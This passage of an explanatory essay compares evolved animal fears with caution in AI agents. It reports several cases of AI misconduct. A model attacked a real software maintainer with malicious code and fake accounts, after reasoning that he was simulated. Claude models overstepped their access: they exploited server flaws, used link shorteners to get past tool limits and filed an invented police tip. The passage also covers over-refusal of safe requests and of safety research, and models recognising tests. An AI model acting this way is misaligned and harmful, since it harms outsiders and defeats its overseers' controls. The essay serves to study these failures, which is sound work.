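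The claim about computers is hard to dispute, and missing cues are only part of the problem. A command that is harmless in a test folder can be disastrous in a company's live records, so a list of dangerous commands can't separate the two cases. An agent could ask a person to confirm every deletion. Suppose confirming takes ten seconds and losing the database would set the company back 1,000 hours of work. By Nesse's rule, the agent should ask whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 360,000. But a person who has approved a thousand harmless deletions may approve the next one without reading it, even if the agent stays as cautious as before.

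Designers can copy the way an evolved fear works into AI without copying the hazard it responds to, such as snakes. Grbic and Risi's instinct networks copied only the idea of a fixed, built-in aversion and took the hazards from the task. The objection that built-in caution misses some hazards still applies to such a system, but the gaps now depend on its designers rather than on evolution.

### How fast designers can revise the list

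Designers can also make an AI cautious about a new hazard when they learn of it. Dunlap's fruit flies needed 40 generations to evolve a new learning bias. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes that the company made within the month. Designers can also make an AI cautious about hazards that have never harmed anyone, which natural selection can't do.

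This is a good reply for hazards that somebody has foreseen or noticed. For other hazards, every copy of a model has the same gap until someone finds it. Suppose a model performs 100,000 tasks a day, one task in a million runs into an unlisted hazard, and finding and fixing the gap takes 30 days. About three accidents will happen before the fix. That may be acceptable if people can reverse the damage, but a later revision won't restore an irreplaceable database.

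### Can a genome specify a fear?

A list of hazards is useful only if something connects each hazard to avoidance. It is unclear how evolution does this even for snakes, because a genome has to influence a brain that has not yet learned what a snake is.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome can do this only for things an animal can sense directly. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) starts with a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. It will probably learn a concept of trees, but nobody knows before training which parts of the network will hold that concept, so nobody can write a program that finds it and attaches a reward to it.

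The same problem arises with death. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't wire up a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid. A built-in fear of irreversible mistakes is impossible for the same reason. The genome can build in a response to certain shapes, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable positions and a detector can be wired to them.

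Turner cites the brains of people born blind, which develop a very different layout, against the suggestion that concepts might end up in roughly the same place in everyone. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, yet they care about others too. He put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events of this kind at 3%.

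The researcher Jan Kulveit objected to Turner's essay on the grounds that animals had systems for regulating hunger and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. In his account, the newer parts of the brain receive signals from these systems as sensations inside the body and learn to predict them. The thought of an armed stranger can then trigger an old fear response, even though the genome contains no concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the genome influences responses to abstract concepts in this way.

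Another critic pointed to imprinting in chicks. A crude detector responds to any large thing moving nearby, which is nearly always a parent, and the chick then learns what its parent looks like. If the first large moving thing is a person or a glider, the chick follows that instead. Turner answered that a chick can see its parent, so imprinting doesn't show that the genome can reach an abstract concept. Both sides accept that simple triggers can guide learning, but they disagree about how reliably it arrives at the right concept.

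### Crude detectors and a learning brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has worked out a version of this idea in detail. His *Two subsystems* (2026) divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns from scratch, and a much smaller Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex and amygdala. The Steering Subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved reflexes and something like the reward function of a reinforcement learning agent.

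On this account, a fear of snakes could start with a crude detector, connected to the eyes, that responds to something long that slithers and sets off a bodily alarm. The Learning Subsystem then learns what predicts the alarm, until a rustle in the grass or the word "snake" is enough to cause fear. Byrnes adds that the Steering Subsystem can also act without any learning, which suits behaviour an animal needs at birth or situations where one mistake is fatal.

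The genome would not need to contain much. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of theories like Turner's, estimates that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or roughly 4 billion connections per gene. These rough guesses make it implausible that genes specify adult fears one by one, but they leave room for a fair number of crude detectors. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a similar 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that a learning system tries to reduce) to train different parts of the cortex.

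In the post *Attention to snakes not fear of snakes*, Kaj Sotala suggested an even simpler mechanism, in which evolution biased the senses and left the fear system unchanged. People look harder at snake-like shapes, so when something frightening happens, they are more likely to connect it with a snake than with a flower.

This fits the results for the babies, who noticed snakes without seeming afraid of them. It fits the monkey results less well, because the monkeys learned better with snakes than with flowers only when they were learning fear, not when they were learning about food. Something must link snakes with fear in particular, as Byrnes's detector would. However, the monkeys were calm when they first saw a toy snake, so either the alarm is too weak to show by itself or a motionless toy doesn't set it off.

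### What the dispute means for training AI

If Turner is right, engineers can't attach a penalty in advance to an AI's own concept of irreversible harm. They have to reward and penalize things they can observe, and the AI may learn something slightly different from what they meant.

The choice of reward function is central in Byrnes's account. Programmers who built an AI with this structure would have to write the reward function, which in humans evolved. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his book-length version, treats how to do this safely as an unsolved problem. The chick that follows a glider shows how it could go wrong. An AI punished whenever it triggered a crude detector for deleted files might learn to avoid triggering the detector rather than to avoid losing data.

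Under Sotala's idea, designers would train an AI to notice certain facts, such as whether it can undo an action or whether it is dealing with a real person, and leave the rest to ordinary learning. But noticing a danger doesn't guarantee avoiding it. S.M., the woman without a working amygdala, readily noticed snakes but wanted to touch them.

Engineers who train language models have one large advantage over the genome, which has to build in caution before the brain has learned anything. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text when engineers begin to train it in caution, so it has a usable concept of irreversible harm that they can refer to in plain words. They still need to ensure that the model acts on this concept.

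### Prohibitions and judgement

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists seven "hard constraints", things Claude must never do whatever anyone tells it, and leaves almost everything else to judgement. The seven include helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, attacking critical infrastructure and carrying out harmful cyber operations that could cause substantial damage. In using its judgement, Claude is supposed to take special care before destructive actions, when it is often worth pausing for a person to confirm, and to be wary of concluding that a situation is unreal.

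The short list of hard constraints resembles hazard-specific caution, and the broad advice resembles general caution. This is only an analogy, since neither came from natural selection and both rely on a model that understands language. The list and the advice also overlap more than the two kinds of evolved caution do. The hard constraints apply to flagrant cases, where Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. A prohibition on harmful cyber operations therefore does little if Claude has convinced itself that its target is a simulation.

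Too much caution leads a model to refuse harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published a test with 250 safe questions. Many contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill (stop) a Python program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the 250 questions outright. The model seems to have reacted to surface features such as these words, much as an animal flees from a stick that looks like a snake.

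More recent refusals involve whole tasks. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do safety research at all. If a model is meant to help make AI safer, these false alarms reduce safety as well as convenience.

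### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

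During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer.

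With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs. This one explicit prohibition was far more effective than 16 facts from which the model could have inferred that it should stop. That is some evidence for prohibitions, though the facts were not instructions to be careful, and designers would have had to foresee the situation to write the prohibition. Three failures in 25 is also a lot for an order not to attack a stranger. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, on experiments from 2025, also found that models often disobeyed direct commands not to misbehave.

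Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included written reasoning about real-world harm.

The institute also created 100 simulated exercises with different details and ran eight models through them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not.

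| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
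| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low attack rate does not always indicate caution. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it saw practical barriers, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have tried. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the results it saw were fabricated.

The low rates for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could mean Anthropic fixed much of the problem within months, which would support the claim that designers can revise quickly. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are more careful or only better at recognising tests.

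### Evidence that the target was fake

Mythos 5 gave many reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers judged 15 types of reason to be clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers now keep such files. In 12%, it cited dates in 2026, although the model itself came out in June 2026. Every invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, and so that the attack was acceptable.

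They call this motivated reasoning, and suggest that training may have favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task. This is a hypothesis, because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. In its September 2026 analysis of other incidents, Anthropic found a similar bias, along with recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

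The argument about the dates is the opposite of general caution. An animal wary of the unfamiliar becomes more careful when something looks odd, but Mythos 5 treated an oddity as a sign that nothing was real, and so a reason to go ahead.

None of these reports compares the models with frightened animals, so any parallel is an analogy. The closest may be with Adolph's babies, who avoided a gap when they were sitting but crawled into the same gap minutes later. Mythos 5 likewise recognised the harm when it answered a question but not during a task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training carried over better to questions than to tasks. But the babies made mistakes because they didn't know what their bodies could do, while Mythos 5 had the relevant facts available. Fear also protects the animal that feels it. Mythos 5 was a danger to somebody else and had nothing of its own to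 lose, so its failure may have had less to do with a lack of fear than with a lack of concern for other people.

The incident only weakly supports the mismatch argument. According to that argument, a system will miss a danger when a familiar cue is absent, but in this case stating the danger in plain words hardly helped.

### Actions on real websites

Less serious cases fit the mismatch argument better. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases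 much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact.

The sensitive form was a police department's page for tips from the public, and Claude filled it in with an invented tip. The danger of a police form comes from who reads it. It has boxes and a button like a pizza order form, so an agent that judged forms by their appearance would have no reason to stop.

Nobody outside the company can tell how common such actions are. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of runs with a problem. The review began in July and was still going on in October, so some of the actions went unnoticed for a while, and nobody could have added them to a list until someone noticed them.

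Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. The tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.
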